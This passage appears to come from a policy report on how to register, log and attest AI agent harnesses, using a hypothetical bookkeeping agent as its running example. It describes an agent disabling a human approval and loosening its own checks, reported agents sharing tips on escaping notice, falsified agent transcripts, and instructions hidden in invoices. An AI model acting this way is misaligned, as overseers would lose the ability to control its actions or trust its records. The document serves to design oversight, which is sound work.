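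The rule would have to define who counts as a user of the bookkeeping agent. Users could be the 2,000 customers, all the employees who type requests, or even the suppliers who depend on the agent for payment. A company that runs its product as an online service can at least count the first two groups. The developer of a free harness usually can't, because one download might sit unused or serve a thousand people.

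A threshold based on the number of users would wrongly cover a horoscope app with a million users. It would miss the attack system that a Chinese state-sponsored group built around Claude Code, which needed very few users to threaten many victims. It would also miss a new product until enough people used it, even if its early customers gave it full access to their bank accounts.

### By the capability it adds

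If the worry is that harnesses make models more capable than their developers' tests suggest, the best-aimed rule would cover the harnesses that do so. The horoscope app would drop out despite its million users, and the three people with the hacking tool would come in despite their size. The quantity to measure is simple to write down:

*added capability = the model's score in this harness − the same model's score in a reference harness*

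Each part of that calculation requires a decision. The choice of reference alone can determine the result, because a harness that looks powerful compared with a poor one may add almost nothing compared with a good free one. The choice of model matters too, since the ranking of harnesses can reverse from one model to another. Another decision is how many runs to do. With the 445 tasks that Liu and Han needed to detect a gain of about five points, testing each of the bookkeeping company's fifty yearly releases, plus the reference once, would take about 22,700 runs a year for a single model.

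The larger difficulty is that someone has to measure the gain before anyone knows who is covered. If developers must do it, all of them, including the designer with her script, have to run the tests to find out whether they are exempt. A rule meant for a few powerful harnesses would then put its most expensive duty on every developer. If the regulator runs the tests, it needs a list of harnesses, which it won't have until it has decided whom to cover.

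If dangerous properties trigger regulation, companies also have an incentive not to investigate them, Ball and Ramakrishnan warn. They are writing about frontier companies, which test their models anyway. A five-person company that has never compared its harness with another would find it even easier to avoid testing.

Goemans and colleagues would avoid most of this work by concentrating on a few fields, such as cybersecurity. In practice, that would select software by its field of use, so it would miss a general-purpose harness that happened to be good at hacking. Measured gains would be more useful later, for deciding which covered developers should have extra duties.

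### The two programs compared

The table uses the broad functional definition, the EU's high-risk class, Ball and Ramakrishnan's $1 billion trigger and the EU's threshold of 45 million users. No law sets a threshold for added capability, so the table uses an assumed gain of five points for that row.

| Line drawn by | Bookkeeping agent | Private script |
|---|---|---|
| What the software does | Covered: it runs a model in a loop with tools | Covered for the same reason |
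| Field of use | Not high-risk, unless the company markets it for any office work or adds credit scoring of individuals | Not high-risk: paying her own invoices is not a listed use |
| Size of company | Not covered: five employees, and no spending on training models | Not covered: one person, and no spending on training models |
| Number of users | Not covered, though a threshold of 1,000 customers would include it | Not covered at any threshold above one |
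| Added capability | Probably not covered, but nobody knows without testing | Probably not covered, and nobody is likely to test it |

Only the functional definition clearly covers the bookkeeping agent, but it also covers the script and the student's exercise. An official could narrow it to harnesses that let a model do something serious, such as move money, change a live system or run commands. An official could also limit it to harnesses that developers supply to other people. The bookkeeping agent would still be covered, but the script would drop out, although it is less cautiously built, because it can lose only its designer's own money. A criminal's private attack tool would also drop out, but its author was unlikely to come forward anyway.

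The first condition needs careful wording. The bookkeeping company could claim that its agent cannot move money because a permission rule forbids it from approving payments. If the law accepted that claim, developers could exempt themselves by describing a rule that nobody had checked. A safer test would be what the agent could do if its permission rules failed.

The second condition leaves a harder choice about whether giving software away counts as supplying it. If it does, the volunteers behind an open-source harness come under the same rules as a company with paying customers. If it doesn't, the rules don't cover mini-SWE-agent or any more dangerous harness that its author gives away.

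## Registering developers, products or agents

Once officials have decided which harness developers a law covers, they still have to find them. They usually use a register, an official list that developers must or may join. A register can list companies, products or individual agents, where an agent is one customer's copy of a product, working on that customer's behalf. The bookkeeping company would have one entry in a register of companies, one in a register of products and 2,000 in a register of agents. Governments have built or drafted registers of all three kinds, most of them in 2026, but none would clearly include the bookkeeping agent as it stands.

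### Companies

New York has opened a portal where the largest developers of frontier models, including OpenAI and Anthropic, must register by 1 January 2027, when the state's AI safety law, the RAISE Act, takes effect. According to The Paypers, a trade publication on payments, the law applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They will also have to publish their safety frameworks, report critical safety incidents within 72 hours and issue transparency reports on their models. A new state body, the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity, and Trust, will oversee them.

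Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The state may also act against a company that fails to register, although a spokesperson declined to explain how. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company covered, but it would probably close the bookkeeping company.

The law doesn't cover the bookkeeping company, which trains no models and earns far too little, or most other harness developers. Some companies on the list write harnesses, such as Claude Code and Codex, but they register because of their models. The list will also be short. If Ball and Ramakrishnan are right that five to ten American firms produce frontier systems, an official hardly needs a portal to find them. The portal is more useful for establishing whom to contact at each company and for making it hard for a company to argue later that it didn't know the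 law applied to it.

The new office can check revenue against a company's accounts, but assurance about safety requires a separate review of the safety frameworks. The office will carry out that review with a new research centre at Binghamton University, which is backed by $55 million in donations and capital and will also evaluate advanced AI systems itself. This arrangement is plausible for ten companies but would not work for thousands.

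A list of companies goes out of date slowly, because a company may keep the same name, address and responsible manager for years while its product changes every week. But because an entry doesn't change with the product, it shows only that the company exists and whom to contact, not what was in the latest release.

New York's model would be easy to extend to smaller developers. The five-person company could supply a name, an address, a list of products and an emergency contact in an afternoon, and a clerk could check most of this against the business register. Open-source harnesses would be harder to register, because the people who maintain one may have no company and may know each other only by their usernames. The entry might then have to name the project and whoever agrees to be its contact.

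### Products

On 8 May 2026, three Chinese government bodies, including the country's internet regulator, issued a policy on agents called the Implementation Opinions on the Standardized Application and Innovative Development of Intelligent Agents. Its proposals differ greatly in force. It raises the idea of a register and, separately, of compulsory filing, but commentators have made both sound firmer than they are.

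Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* translates the recommendation on registration as "Explore the creation of agent registration platforms". The platforms would manage agents' digital identities, let people search for agents, and hold declarations of what each agent can do, along with information about developers, deployment methods, interface protocols and compliance certificates. The passage doesn't require anyone to register anything, and it appears under technical foundations, next to a recommendation about internet addressing, rather than under security.

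The passage on filing is stronger. In sensitive sectors and key industries, the internet regulator and the relevant sector regulators "shall" decide where agents may operate, and apply measures such as filing, testing and product recalls in accordance with laws and standards. But this instruction is addressed to regulators, so a developer must file only if another law already requires it, or once a regulator writes a rule for its sector. Geopolitechs' own commentary says these sectors "will face" filing, testing and recalls, which is a reasonable forecast but a poor description of what developers must do now. *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, more accurately calls the document "guidelines".

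A company selling the bookkeeping agent in China could not tell from the Opinions alone whether it would face the stricter treatment, because the passage on filing doesn't list the sensitive sectors. The Opinions place office work among the lower-risk fields, where they favour self-assessment, reporting, platform rules and self-regulation by the industry. But the agent also prepares payments, and Geopolitechs expects some financial agents to face the stricter treatment.

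The best reason to list products is probably that officials may need to recall them. To recall a faulty agent, an official has to know its name, which releases have the fault and who can withdraw them. If the bookkeeping company hosts its own product, it can replace a bad release for all 2,000 customers at once. The author of a downloadable harness can publish a corrected version, but the old copies keep running until their owners replace them.

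The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, includes a product register. Before selling a system for one of the high-risk uses listed in the Act, a provider has to register itself and the system in an EU database. The entry covers the provider's contact details, the system's name and purpose, a short description of its inputs and operating logic, the countries where it is on sale, and whether the provider has withdrawn or recalled it. Most of this is public, but entries for police and migration systems go into a restricted section. Providers of systems for critical infrastructure register nationally instead.

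The provider writes the entry and must keep it up to date. The entry must describe the system's purpose and logic, but the form has no separate field for an agent's tools or permission rules, which an official would most want to know about a harness. In practice, providers have little to enter yet because of the postponement to December 2027, and the bookkeeping agent would remain unregistered even after that date.

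Someone also has to read the entries, and in a country without a supervisor a false entry may go unnoticed for a long time. ERR News' *European Commission demands Estonia quickly develop AI supervision framework* reports that Estonia has not yet set up a national framework for supervising the Act and that the Commission has criticised the delay. The justice minister, Liisa Pakosta, expects the necessary decisions early in the next parliament's term and would prefer a single authority for the whole EU.

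Even an honest entry goes out of date sooner than a company's address does. If every release needed a new filing, the bookkeeping company would file about fifty times a year, mostly to report changes that don't affect safety. It would make more sense to require a new filing only when a release makes the existing entry false. The company would then file after adding a connection to customers' banks, but not after correcting a spelling mistake. It would have to judge each week whether a filing was needed, and an official would usually learn of a mistake only after something had happened.

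### Individual agents

Estonia is trying to register agents themselves. In June 2026 Prime Minister Kristen Michal backed a plan for what the government called "AI ID codes". The government's announcement, *Estonia to become first country to create digital identities for AI agents* (2026), described agents acting for people, companies or organisations within defined limits. According to ERR News' *Estonia to become first country to issue ID codes to AI agents* (2026), an owner might allow an agent only to view data, prepare a document, draw up a payment or spend up to a fixed amount. Such limits would suit the bookkeeping agent well.

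The state had scaled back the plan by September, when Anni Lehari, the leader of its project on agents, said that agents would not receive personal identification codes and that the announcement had been a communications tactic. In ERR News' *AI agents will not get Estonian ID codes*, Lehari argued that people's existing codes underpin trust in the digital state, and that attaching such an unpredictable technology to them would be a mistake.

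The remaining proposal is a bill that would let people voluntarily register an "agent code". The code would belong to the person, who could use it to mark what an agent does on their behalf in public and private information systems. A central database would show whose agent it was. ERR News' *Experts consider Estonia's plan to register AI agents dangerous* reports that an earlier version allowed companies to register agents and individuals to register several, but the current plan allows only private individuals to register, with one agent each.

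This register fits the wrong one of the two programs compared earlier. The freelance designer could register her private script if she lived in Estonia, but the bookkeeping company's customers could not register their copies because they are businesses.

The bill responds to a real problem, however. One of Estonia's e-residents (foreigners with access to the country's digital services) has described using Claude to deal with the tax authority and manage bank accounts, stepping in only occasionally to enter a security code. The bank sees an ordinary login by its customer. If a payment goes wrong, the bank's records don't show whether a person or a program made it.

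Cybernetica, a company that helped build Estonia's digital state, sent the government eleven pages of criticism and called the bill dangerous in its current form. Its development manager, Arne Ansper, explained the main fault in an interview, ERR's *Cybernetica arendusjuht*. Suppose the designer registers a code for an agent that may prepare payments but not approve them, then connects her ID card to the computer and gives the agent her PIN codes. When the agent logs in to the bank, the card proves only that the login is hers. The agent can present itself either as the restricted program or as the designer with all her rights, and Ansper expects it to abuse that choice sooner or later.

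The remedy is a separate credential for the agent, tied to a smaller set of rights. Someone with a hundred agents on different jobs would need a hundred credentials. Ansper argues that each would have to be as secure as an ID card, because people who gave all their powers to a weaker credential would lower the security of the whole system. With good credentials, the central register might be unnecessary. Banks and public bodies could issue limited access themselves, using technology from the EU's planned digital identity wallet, and still trace what an agent did.

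Ansper is right that a code cannot limit an agent. It could still help with tracing, since a bank could use it to find transactions that honest customers had marked as made by an agent. But it would fail when an agent or a thief posed as the customer.

The Estonian Association of Information Technology and Telecommunications thinks the government is moving in the right direction but opposed the bill as drafted. Its president, Ats Albre, finds it unclear who is responsible for what when, for example, a business owner asks an agent to submit data to the statistics office. Albre wants the person to remain responsible, and compares this to an owner's responsibility for a robot vacuum cleaner that spreads a dog's mess across the floor.

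That is a sensible default for the designer and her script, but it is less satisfactory for a bought product. If the bookkeeping agent approved a payment because a release had broken its permission rule, an agent code would lead the bank to the customer, who did nothing wrong and cannot inspect the product's software. Estonia's register would lead to the harness developer only if the entry also named the product.

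The country's data protection authority questioned what an entry could prove, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Kratt Nation paper puts the AI agent’s leash in the receiving system*. An entry could prove that a person had registered a code, but not that the agent had taken a particular action or that the person had agreed to it. It also would not establish which software was involved, because the designer could rewrite her script or replace it with another program and keep the same code.

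Another objection concerns privacy. In the opinion piece *Kas loovutame oma isiku- ja tahtevabaduse algoritmidele?*, the public administration expert Kivipuur complains that nobody has carried out data protection impact assessments. Kivipuur also reports the Competition Authority's objection that nobody has assessed the economic risks and benefits of agent codes, including those of offering them to e-residents. How much privacy people would lose depends on the technical design, which does not exist yet. The state could build up a record of which services each person used if every bank and public office had to query the central database whenever an agent logged in, but not if they could verify a credential on their own.

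Äripäev's *Vahtras tahab AI-agentide eelnõuga kiiresti edasi liikuda, kriitikud tõmbavad pidurit* (2026) reports that ministries and other bodies had only 12 days to comment on the bill. By the deadline, no ministry had approved it, and only the Government Office had.

The economy minister, Liina Vahtras, replies that the bill forces nobody to do anything. Vahtras wants to change the law first because, in the minister's experience, legislation often holds up innovation. If the engineers then find separate credentials too complicated or too expensive, the state can drop the idea at little cost. This is a fair answer to people who fear a waste of money, but it does not address Ansper's concern that people will use a scheme with weak credentials.

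The cabinet approved the bill on 12 November 2026, according to *Estonia’s Code for AI* (Teige, 2026). Its stated aims are to distinguish a person's actions from an agent's and to ensure that an agent's actions are safe, controllable and linked to a particular person (Деловые ведомости, *Правительство одобрило создание кода для ИИ-агентов, вызвавшее критику*, 2026). A code might distinguish an agent's actions and link them to a person, but it cannot make them safe. Vahtras hoped to amend the law by the end of the year. That leaves parliament little time, since there were only two sitting weeks after a late recess (ERR News, *Opposition stalls 2027 budget and climate law debates*).

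An Estonian working group has proposed putting an agent's limits in the systems that receive its actions, ComplexDiscovery reports. The bank would then refuse the bookkeeping agent's approval even if the harness allowed it. This is a better safeguard than any register because it works even when the harness developer has made a mistake, but it is slow to build. Lehari counts 800 direct public services in Estonia and admits that the state does not yet have a secure way for AI to operate within them. RIA's *Reason Reserve / Aruait* describes the project meant to find one as preparing the rules and technical foundations for verifying agents' authority. The project has €1 million and runs until the end of 2028.

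### Registration in exchange for access

Developers have little reason to join a voluntary register. A discussion draft released on 29 June 2026 by Mark Warner, a Democratic US senator, would give them an incentive by tying registration to access to large online platforms. Platforms with more than 50 million US customers or subscribers would have to let consumers use outside agents to shop, manage accounts and post content, but only if the agent's provider had registered with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency.

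Biometric Update's *US Senator’s draft legislation targets privacy, safety of AI agents* describes a bill under which the FTC could let a provider register by attesting that it meets the terms. Within 180 days, the FTC or an independent certification body would evaluate the submission. A certified provider would be presumed to comply with the law's main duties, which are to act in the user's interest, to take care and to use the user's data only for the task at hand. An opponent could rebut that presumption with evidence. A provider that broke these duties could lose its registration and therefore its access.

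This partly solves the problem of finding developers, because those who want access come forward on their own. The platforms would also do much of the daily enforcement by turning away unregistered agents. The draft would also address what Cybernetica found missing in Estonia by directing the US standards agency, NIST, to identify or develop standards for checking an agent's identity and registration status, and for limited credentials that a user can revoke.

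Many platforms have agents of their own, though, and would gain by keeping rivals out. The draft tries to prevent this. A platform could turn away an agent whose provider repeatedly facilitated fraud, or one that kept acting after the user had withdrawn consent. It could also set security standards, but it would have to publish them, explain each refusal and report the grounds to the FTC. The provider could correct the fault or appeal.

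The evaluation is slow for this kind of software. The bookkeeping company would issue about 25 releases in 180 days, so an evaluator who took the full time might approve a version no longer in use. It is also hard to know what to test. Goodman (2026), in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, supports much of the aim but warns that it is technically very hard to keep an agent faithful to its user and to verify that it has stayed so. Even a willing provider may not fully control what its agent does.

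Accounts of the draft differ on what would go on the list. Biometric Update describes providers registering themselves, while Goodman describes them registering their agents. Registering providers could let a company add a riskier agent under its existing registration, but registering agents would require somebody to decide when a new release becomes a new agent.

The bookkeeping agent would need to register only if it worked through one of these very large platforms, and possibly not even then, since the draft is written for consumers and the agent's customers are businesses. Warner had not formally introduced the bill when DLA Piper's *Senator Warner's discussion draft on securing AI agents* (2026) described it on 1 July. Even without the bill, a bank of any size could apply its main idea by refusing to connect to an agent whose developer was not on an official list.

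### An entry for the bookkeeping agent

A useful entry for the bookkeeping agent would have to borrow from all these schemes. It might look like this:

| Field | Entry | Who could confirm it | What would make it false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Legal name, country and an emergency telephone number | The business register, apart from the telephone number | The company moves, closes or changes hands |
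| Product and purpose | Reads invoices and prepares payments for small businesses | Anyone who compares it with the sales page | The company adds a use, such as credit scoring |
| Model and framework | The name and version of each | The model provider, for the model; a code auditor, for the framework | The company switches either one |
| Worst action if the permission rules fail | Approves a payment from a customer's account | The customer's bank, which knows what the agent's login allows | The login gains or loses rights |
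| Permission rules | The harness blocks every approval | Someone who inspects or tests the current release | Any release that changes or breaks the rule |
| Customer's copy | Agent code, customer's name, spending limit and date of authorisation | The customer and its bank | The customer changes the limit or cancels |

Some of the registered information should stay out of public view. A searchable list of agents that could approve payments would help thieves, and a company may regard its choice of model and framework as a trade secret. Officials could see those fields without publishing them.

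The last row also differs from the others because the register would need 2,000 versions of it, which would change as customers came and went. The developer and the banks need that information anyway to run the service. Leaving it with them and letting officials ask for it after an incident would be simpler than copying it into a central database.

The entry's usefulness would depend on what went wrong. Werbach argues in *Agents, Inc* that the law needs ways to identify who is responsible for an agent, trace what caused the harm, establish who gave the agent its authority and, in some cases, ensure there is money to pay for the harm. The entry would mainly help identify those responsible.

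The register would be most valuable after a bad release. Suppose an update misreads foreign currencies and the agent drafts inflated payments for 200 customers. A bank that notices the pattern could look up the product, call the emergency number and have the company withdraw the release the same day. Without the register, each of the 200 businesses might assume the error was its own and complain separately.

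The register entry would help less if a supplier hid an instruction in an invoice. The agent might draft a payment to the wrong account, and a busy customer might approve it. Investigators would find the company through the register, and the company's records might show which invoice contained the instruction. But the register would not have stopped the payment, and it has no information about the supplier.

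The entry would not help if a customer's clerk gave the agent their own bank login to save time, because the bank would see the clerk approving payments and have no reason to check a register of agents. Amazon's outage in December 2025 had a similar cause. Kiro acted with an engineer's permissions, which were broader than expected, and nobody there needed a register to find out whose agent it was.

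Agents that avoid detection are an even harder case. A research group called Nightingale Collective claims that in May 2026 OpenAI's agents began using a German programmers' wiki as a message board, making 15,000 edits and sharing tips on how to escape notice. The group published its findings only in September, according to ERR News, and OpenAI responded that it could not comment in substance because it had not been given the report. An identifier on each edit would have shown the wiki's volunteers on the first day whose agents these were. But agents sharing such tips would have been unlikely to attach one voluntarily, so the wiki would have had to reject every edit that lacked proof of who or what had made it.

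The entry is least reliable about the permission rules, which protect the customers' money. The company might accidentally break its rule against approvals in the next release. The claim that the harness blocks every approval would stay in the entry, because the company would still believe it.

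## What an inspector would need to observe

Suppose one of the bookkeeping company's customers loses money, and an inspector wants to know whether the agent was under control at the time. The inspector would have to establish which model the harness called, which tools and permissions it gave the model, which checks it ran on the results, and whether any of these changed during the run.

Even an accurate description of the release in the official register would leave those questions open. Customers run each release with their own settings and instructions, and one of them may have chosen a cheaper model. Tools can also change without the company's knowledge. Gertler and colleagues mention the "rug pull", an attack in which a tool changes after someone has vetted it but is still trusted. If the agent looks up suppliers through another firm's online service, that firm could rewrite the service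 the day after a release, and the release notes would still be accurate.

An inspector also cannot tell from the agent's finished work whether the harness applied its rules. Programmers often put rules for a coding agent in a file the agent reads, or in hooks, which can refuse a tool call before it runs. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) points out that a session that never loaded a rule still produces finished code, and the code does not show whether the rule was in force. Similarly, a correct draft payment does not show that the harness compared it with the invoice.

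### Five records of one run

Gertler and colleagues propose that developers keep five records in a common format. At release, the developer records what shipped, including the version, the model and the setup of each of the eight components. The developer also lists which parts may change afterwards and who can authorize those changes. When a run begins, a recorder saves the configuration actually in use, including the customer's own settings. It adds an entry for each material change during the run. When the run ends, it saves the final configuration and the outcome. The start, change and end records together make up a run record.

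A change is material if it alters any of the eight components, the model, or the ability to keep and reverse changes. The entry for each material change gives the old and new values, who or what asked for the change, who authorised it, how long it lasted and whether anyone reversed it. The scheme does not require copying every tool call or reply, so a bookkeeping run in which nothing changed would produce only entries for its start and end.

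The records are most useful when an agent can alter its own harness. Frontier coding agents already write some of their own harness code and settings. Suppose the bookkeeping company allows this so that its agent can get past small obstacles when nobody is in the office. At 18:00 on Tuesday, the agent starts work on 300 invoices for one customer.

- **18:10.** The harness rejects a draft payment because a bank fee makes it slightly larger than the invoice total. The agent loosens the check to accept anything within 10%.
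- **18:25.** Several invoices show new account numbers. The agent adds a tool that can write to the customer's list of suppliers. The harness requires a person to approve each use of the tool.
- **18:40.** Everyone has gone home, so the agent turns that approval off.

Each change has an innocent explanation. Together, they allow a forged invoice to redirect a real supplier's payments to a new account, and the harness no longer requires the amounts to be right. The rule against approving payments still holds, so the company's register entry is still true. But the customer who approves the payments on Wednesday morning may notice only the familiar suppliers' names. Gertler and colleagues use the same sequence of a loosened test, write access and a lost approval to illustrate what they call "progressive envelope degradation", in which the full loss of control may not be visible in any single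 step.

| Record | Contents for the bookkeeping agent | What it reveals about Tuesday |
|---|---|---|
| What shipped | Drafts must equal the invoice total; three tools, none able to write to the supplier list | How far the evening's settings departed from the product the company released |
| What may change | The agent may adjust the invoice check; only the company may add tools or alter approvals | The new tool and the lost approval broke the company's own limits, but the looser check did not |
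| Configuration at the start | The shipped settings, plus the customer's instruction to pay one supplier first | Nobody had made these changes before 18:00 |
| Material changes | Three entries with times, old and new values, and the agent as requester | When each change took effect, and that no person authorised it |
| State at the end | A 10% tolerance, four tools, no approval for changes to suppliers | The weaker controls that the next run could inherit |

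If the agent had restored all three settings before finishing, the start and end records would match, and only the entries for material changes would show what happened in between. If a clerk had instead loosened the check on Monday, the records of Tuesday's run would not include the change, and the inspector would find it only by comparing the configuration at the start of the run with what the company shipped. The list of permitted changes also shows that the company let the agent adjust a check on its own work, which it should never have allowed.

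Claude Code, which Gertler and colleagues use as their example, does not automatically produce the start, change and end records. An inspector could reconstruct part of them from its session logs and permission events. The EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to log events automatically, but it does not prescribe a common record of the harness.

Developers may object that these records would reveal their designs. Gertler and colleagues accept that the public version need not contain source code or private prompts. A company could instead publish a hash of each file, a short string of characters computed from the file's contents that changes if they do. It would still have to keep the original files for an authorised inspector, because nobody can recover the settings from a hash.

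### Keeping the recorder out of the agent's reach

An agent that can turn off an approval may also be able to leave that change out of the record. Gertler and colleagues report that METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that some of the agents' own transcripts were falsified in places.

Operating systems deal with this problem by having the kernel, their protected core, write the audit trail. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) contrasts this with AI agents whose transcripts sit in files that their own tools can modify. The bookkeeping company could run its recorder on another machine, where it would accept new entries from the harness but not let the agent edit old ones.

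That would protect the record from the agent but not from the company, which controls both machines. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) grades logs by how hard they are to falsify. The weakest have no protection. In an append-only log, nobody can delete or reorder entries. In a hash-chained log, each entry also contains the hash of the one before, so altering an old entry breaks every later link. In the strongest, the system signs the entries with a secret key, which Nian and colleagues say lets outsiders verify the log without relying on the system that produced it.

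*Hearsay* (2026) uses a stricter test. An outsider must be able to check the log against something the harness did not write, so a chain signed only by the harness does not qualify. This is the better standard for an inspector, because a company that holds the signing key could rewrite Tuesday's log on Wednesday, recompute the chain and sign it again. If the company had to send the latest hash to the regulator every hour, the regulator could detect the change, and the hash would disclose nothing readable about the company's customers.

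Even a log that nobody can alter may omit things. Gertler and colleagues therefore want the inspector to compare what the developer declared, what the recorder logged and what someone else observed. On Tuesday, the company would have declared that changes to suppliers need approval, and a faulty log might show no change to that rule. The customer's accounting database, which is outside the harness, might show a new account number at 18:52 with no approver's name. The inspector could not tell from this mismatch whether the agent bypassed the approval or the recorder missed a change to the rule, but would know where to look.

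To catch such gaps earlier, Gertler and colleagues suggest identifying the recorder and the initial configuration when a run starts, checking that no entries are missing from the log, and periodically comparing the log with the observed configuration. They also want developers to declare which components nobody can observe and when recording has failed.

### How attestation works

Attestation is cryptographic evidence that a particular piece of software is the one running. For the bookkeeping agent, it could work like this:

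1. The company, or an outside auditor, approves a release. A program computes a hash of the harness code, the tool list and the standing instructions. With SHA-256, a widely used method, the result is 64 characters long, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash.
2. The approver signs the hash with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm who signed it and that nobody has altered it since.
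3. When a run starts, a program outside the agent's control computes the hash again from the code, tools and instructions actually loaded.
4. That program, or the bank the agent wants to use, compares the two hashes. It lets the run continue if they match and refuses if they don't.
5. The check repeats during the run, because a tool that was absent at 18:00 may be there at 18:25.

Real designs often leave out some of this. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) describes a simulated system that compares the model, the tools and a hash of the system prompt with their approved versions, and refuses to run the agent if anything differs. It checks only once, when a request first arrives, so it would have missed everything the bookkeeping agent did after 18:00. It also doesn't measure the machine the agent runs on. The paper acknowledges that a full version would cover the compiled program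 and the host, and would let someone check the measurements remotely.

If an inspector checks remotely, a dishonest company could run altered software and send the approved hash. Some processors prevent this with a protected area called a trusted execution environment. The hardware computes a hash of the code loaded there and signs it with a key that the company does not hold.

*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) uses this hardware to show that a safety check ran. The developer puts the check in an open-source program, which the hardware measures, and then loads the private agent into that program. Every answer comes with a signed document containing the measurement and a hash of the request and the answer. A customer can then confirm, without seeing the agent's code, that the known check handled that answer. This suits a company that wants to protect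 its trade secrets, but it proves much more about the check than about the agent.

Internet standards bodies have developed some of what an inspector would need. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) cites a general architecture from 2023 and a standard format for attestation tokens from 2025, but the formats for reporting results were still drafts in May 2026. The architecture separates the machine that supplies the evidence (such as the company's server), the verifier that checks it (such as an auditor) and the party that relies on the result (such as the customer's bank). *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) argues that an overseer who knows an agent runs on verified hardware must also verify which tools it can use, which data it can reach and what limits apply.

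### Checking the tools at every access

In *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, Zhou (2026) built a system that does this for tools. A model receives tool descriptions and a user's messages as the same kind of text, but they affect security differently. Tools determine which actions the agent can take, while messages influence which ones it chooses. Tools also change less often. Zhou's system therefore requires fresh authorisation whenever the tools change, but only logs the conversation.

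Each agent carries a signed certificate, similar to the ones that identify websites. It names the approved model and contains a single hash of the whole tool list, computed from each tool's identity, version, code and permissions. When the agent asks for access to something, the system applies this rule:

*access is allowed only if the hash of the tools now loaded = the hash in the certificate*

It also checks that a trusted authority issued the certificate, that nobody has revoked it, and that the agent is not asking for more than the certificate allows. On Tuesday, the new tool would have changed the hash at 18:25, and the system would have refused the agent access before it could alter any supplier. The system would also have caught the lost approval if the company had listed approvals among the tool's permissions. It would have missed the looser invoice check if that check sat elsewhere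 in the harness.

The system adds very little computing time. Verifying a certificate took 0.097 milliseconds, and all the checks plus a log entry took about 0.62 milliseconds, on tool calls that typically last 50 to 500 milliseconds. In a test with five cooperating agents and a real model, the system added about 10 milliseconds to a run of roughly a minute, or less than 0.02%. Zhou estimates that an agent with ten tools updated weekly would need about 520 certificate operations a year. These would take a fraction of a second in total, but someone would still have to decide whether to sign each update.

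The system detected all seven attacks that Zhou staged, including a swapped tool and a falsified log, and raised no false alarms in 90 clean runs. Zhou designed both the attacks and the defence, so the results show that the mechanism works as intended, but they are weaker evidence of how it would fare against an attacker who had studied it.

A company might not want to show its tool list to every bank. An alternative version lets an agent prove that its certificate is valid while revealing only selected details. Verification then takes 13.8 milliseconds, which is about 140 times longer than the regular version but still hard to notice.

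Several limits that Zhou acknowledges would affect the bookkeeping agent. The hash covers the source code of an open-source tool, but only the public description of a closed one. The firm behind the supplier service could therefore carry out its rug pull unnoticed, as long as the name, version and interface stayed the same. The hash does not cover the agent's memory or the customer's instructions. A certificate can record that an agent may run code but not what code it will run, so Zhou calls that ability "semantically unbounded". With a command-line harness such as mini-SWE-agent, the tool list could stay the same whatever the model did.

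The log also needs a trustworthy operator. Signatures and hash chains reveal altered entries, but Zhou assumes that the operator will not leave entries out or change their order. If the bookkeeping company ran its own log, the inspector would have to trust the company being inspected. Zhou suggests using several operators or a public log instead.

A certificate can name the approved model, but this does not prove that the provider ran it. Without special hardware, Zhou relies on replay, in which the inspector runs the declared model again on recorded inputs and compares the outputs. Suppose a substitute model would give itself away on a fraction *p* of requests. Its chance of passing *n* independent checks is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting that chance at 1% gives the largest fraction that the checks could plausibly have missed:

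*p = 1 − 0.01^(1/n)*

With 200 checks, *p* is 2.3%, so the inspector could be 99% confident that a substitute would differ noticeably on at most about 7 in every 300 similar invoices. This is reassuring about random faults, but much less so about a substitute designed to misbehave only on one supplier's invoices.

Replay also works only if a model gives nearly the same answer twice. Zhou tested nine models with settings that minimise randomness and scored each pair of outputs from 0 to 1 by how closely their characters matched. Pairs from Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 0.987, but pairs from Kimi K2.5 averaged only 0.169. Pairs from different models averaged 0.114, and the best cut-off for telling same-model pairs from different-model pairs was 0.146. Kimi's average is so close to that cut-off that an honest run could easily look as if another model had been substituted.

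### What a matching hash leaves open

If the bookkeeping company made a mistake in its rule against approving payments, and the approver signed the release without noticing, every run would match the signed hash and could still approve payments. A match shows only that somebody approved that version of the software. Its safety depends on how well that person examined it, which is a job for a code audit.

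*AI Identity* (2026) makes the same point about secure hardware, which will run whatever code its owner loads. It adds that neither attestation nor a log can verify that an agent's intent was legitimate. If a supplier hides an instruction in an invoice and the agent follows it by drafting a payment to a thief, the agent's code, tools and permissions all stay the same.

One response is to attest behaviour as well as software. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026), which concerns agents on supercomputers, describes a system that derives limits from the job a user has authorised and checks the agent's actions against them. Given the job "get this week's payments ready", such a system might bar the agent from editing the supplier list. That would have stopped Tuesday's changes to suppliers even if the company had approved the new tool. The system might not stop the thief's payment, because the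 customer did ask the agent to draft payments.

### Records of what the agent did

After a loss, the inspector also needs to know what the agent did with its tools, which requires a more detailed log than the run record. Nian and colleagues argue that an auditor must be able to establish what happened, in what context, whether it broke a rule, who was responsible and whether the evidence is trustworthy. If any of these is missing, the verdict is incomplete or unreliable.

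A simple proof shows that nobody can tell from a log whether an agent complied with a rule if the relevant entries all lack a piece of information needed to decide, however many entries there are. Suppose a person must approve every change to a supplier's bank details. If the log records the time, the tool and the new account number but not whether anyone approved the change, an inspector can't tell a proper change from an improper one. An official should therefore write the rules first and derive the required log fields from them.

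Context matters because an isolated action can look innocent. Nian and colleagues describe an agent that tries to send an email, meets a policy check, rewrites the message and gets a person's approval on the second attempt. If the log contains only the final email, an auditor cannot tell whether the agent corrected a mistake or found a way round the policy.

*Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) gives a sample log entry that links a tool call to the session, the agent's plan, the permission used and the version of the policy that allowed the call. An inspector could search such entries for every time an agent used a permission after changing its plan.

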